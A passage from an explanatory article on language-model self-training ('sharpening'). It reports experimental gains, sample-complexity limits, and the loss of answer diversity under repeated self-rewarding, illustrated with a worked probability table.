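Huang and colleagues tested this with small models. They drew 50 answers to each question, trained the model on the most likely one, and compared random samples from the trained model with greedy decoding from the original. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by a relative 19% on hard mathematics problems, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics. Mistral 7B gained 9% on the hard problems, with a large margin of error. They had picked combinations of model and task that looked promising and reported the best point during training, so typical gains would probably be smaller.

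The models in these experiments never gave a verdict, so a gain from self-training doesn't require a separate ability to judge. Comparing a model trained on the answers it approves with one trained on the answers it gives most often could show whether the verdicts add anything. Li and colleagues didn't include that comparison. Their plan arithmetic result is still hard to explain by sharpening alone, because the original validator was so much more accurate than the generator.

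### Limits of repeated self-training

Sharpening can only work with answers the model sometimes produces. If the best answer has a probability of 1 in 50, finding it once takes about 50 samples, and for a long proof the number could be enormous. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs samples in proportion to the number needed to find the best answer once. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can do better under further assumptions about the model.

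The other limit is that the highest-scoring answer has to be good. If that answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model wrong every time, as greedy decoding does. Even a score that usually favours right answers can pick a wrong one. When GPT-3.5 chose the most likely of its own answers to school mathematics problems, drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, because short answers are more likely but leave out the reasoning. Yuan's judge may instead have been biased towards long answers.

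Repeating the process strengthens these effects. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which each round uses the current model's own log-probabilities as the reward. If each round reaches the best result in the formula above with β = 1, it squares the probabilities and rescales them. For a model that initially names helium, neon or argon when asked for a noble gas, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probabilities would change as follows.

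| | Helium | Neon | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After 1 round | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| After 2 rounds | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| After 3 rounds | 98% | 2% | 0.1% |

All three answers are right, so accuracy stays the same while variety almost disappears. The loss of variety also makes later selection less useful, since drawing 100 answers doesn't help if they are all the same. If the favoured answer is wrong, the model soon stops producing the right answer that a validator could have picked out.

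The table isn't a forecast, because real training changes the generator less in each round, and new prompts or a separate judge can change the direction of training. The experiments also don't show how long the gains last. Li and colleagues stopped after three rounds, when the generator's average score had already begun to fall. Yuan and colleagues stopped at their third version, when the win rate was still rising, but they expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings.
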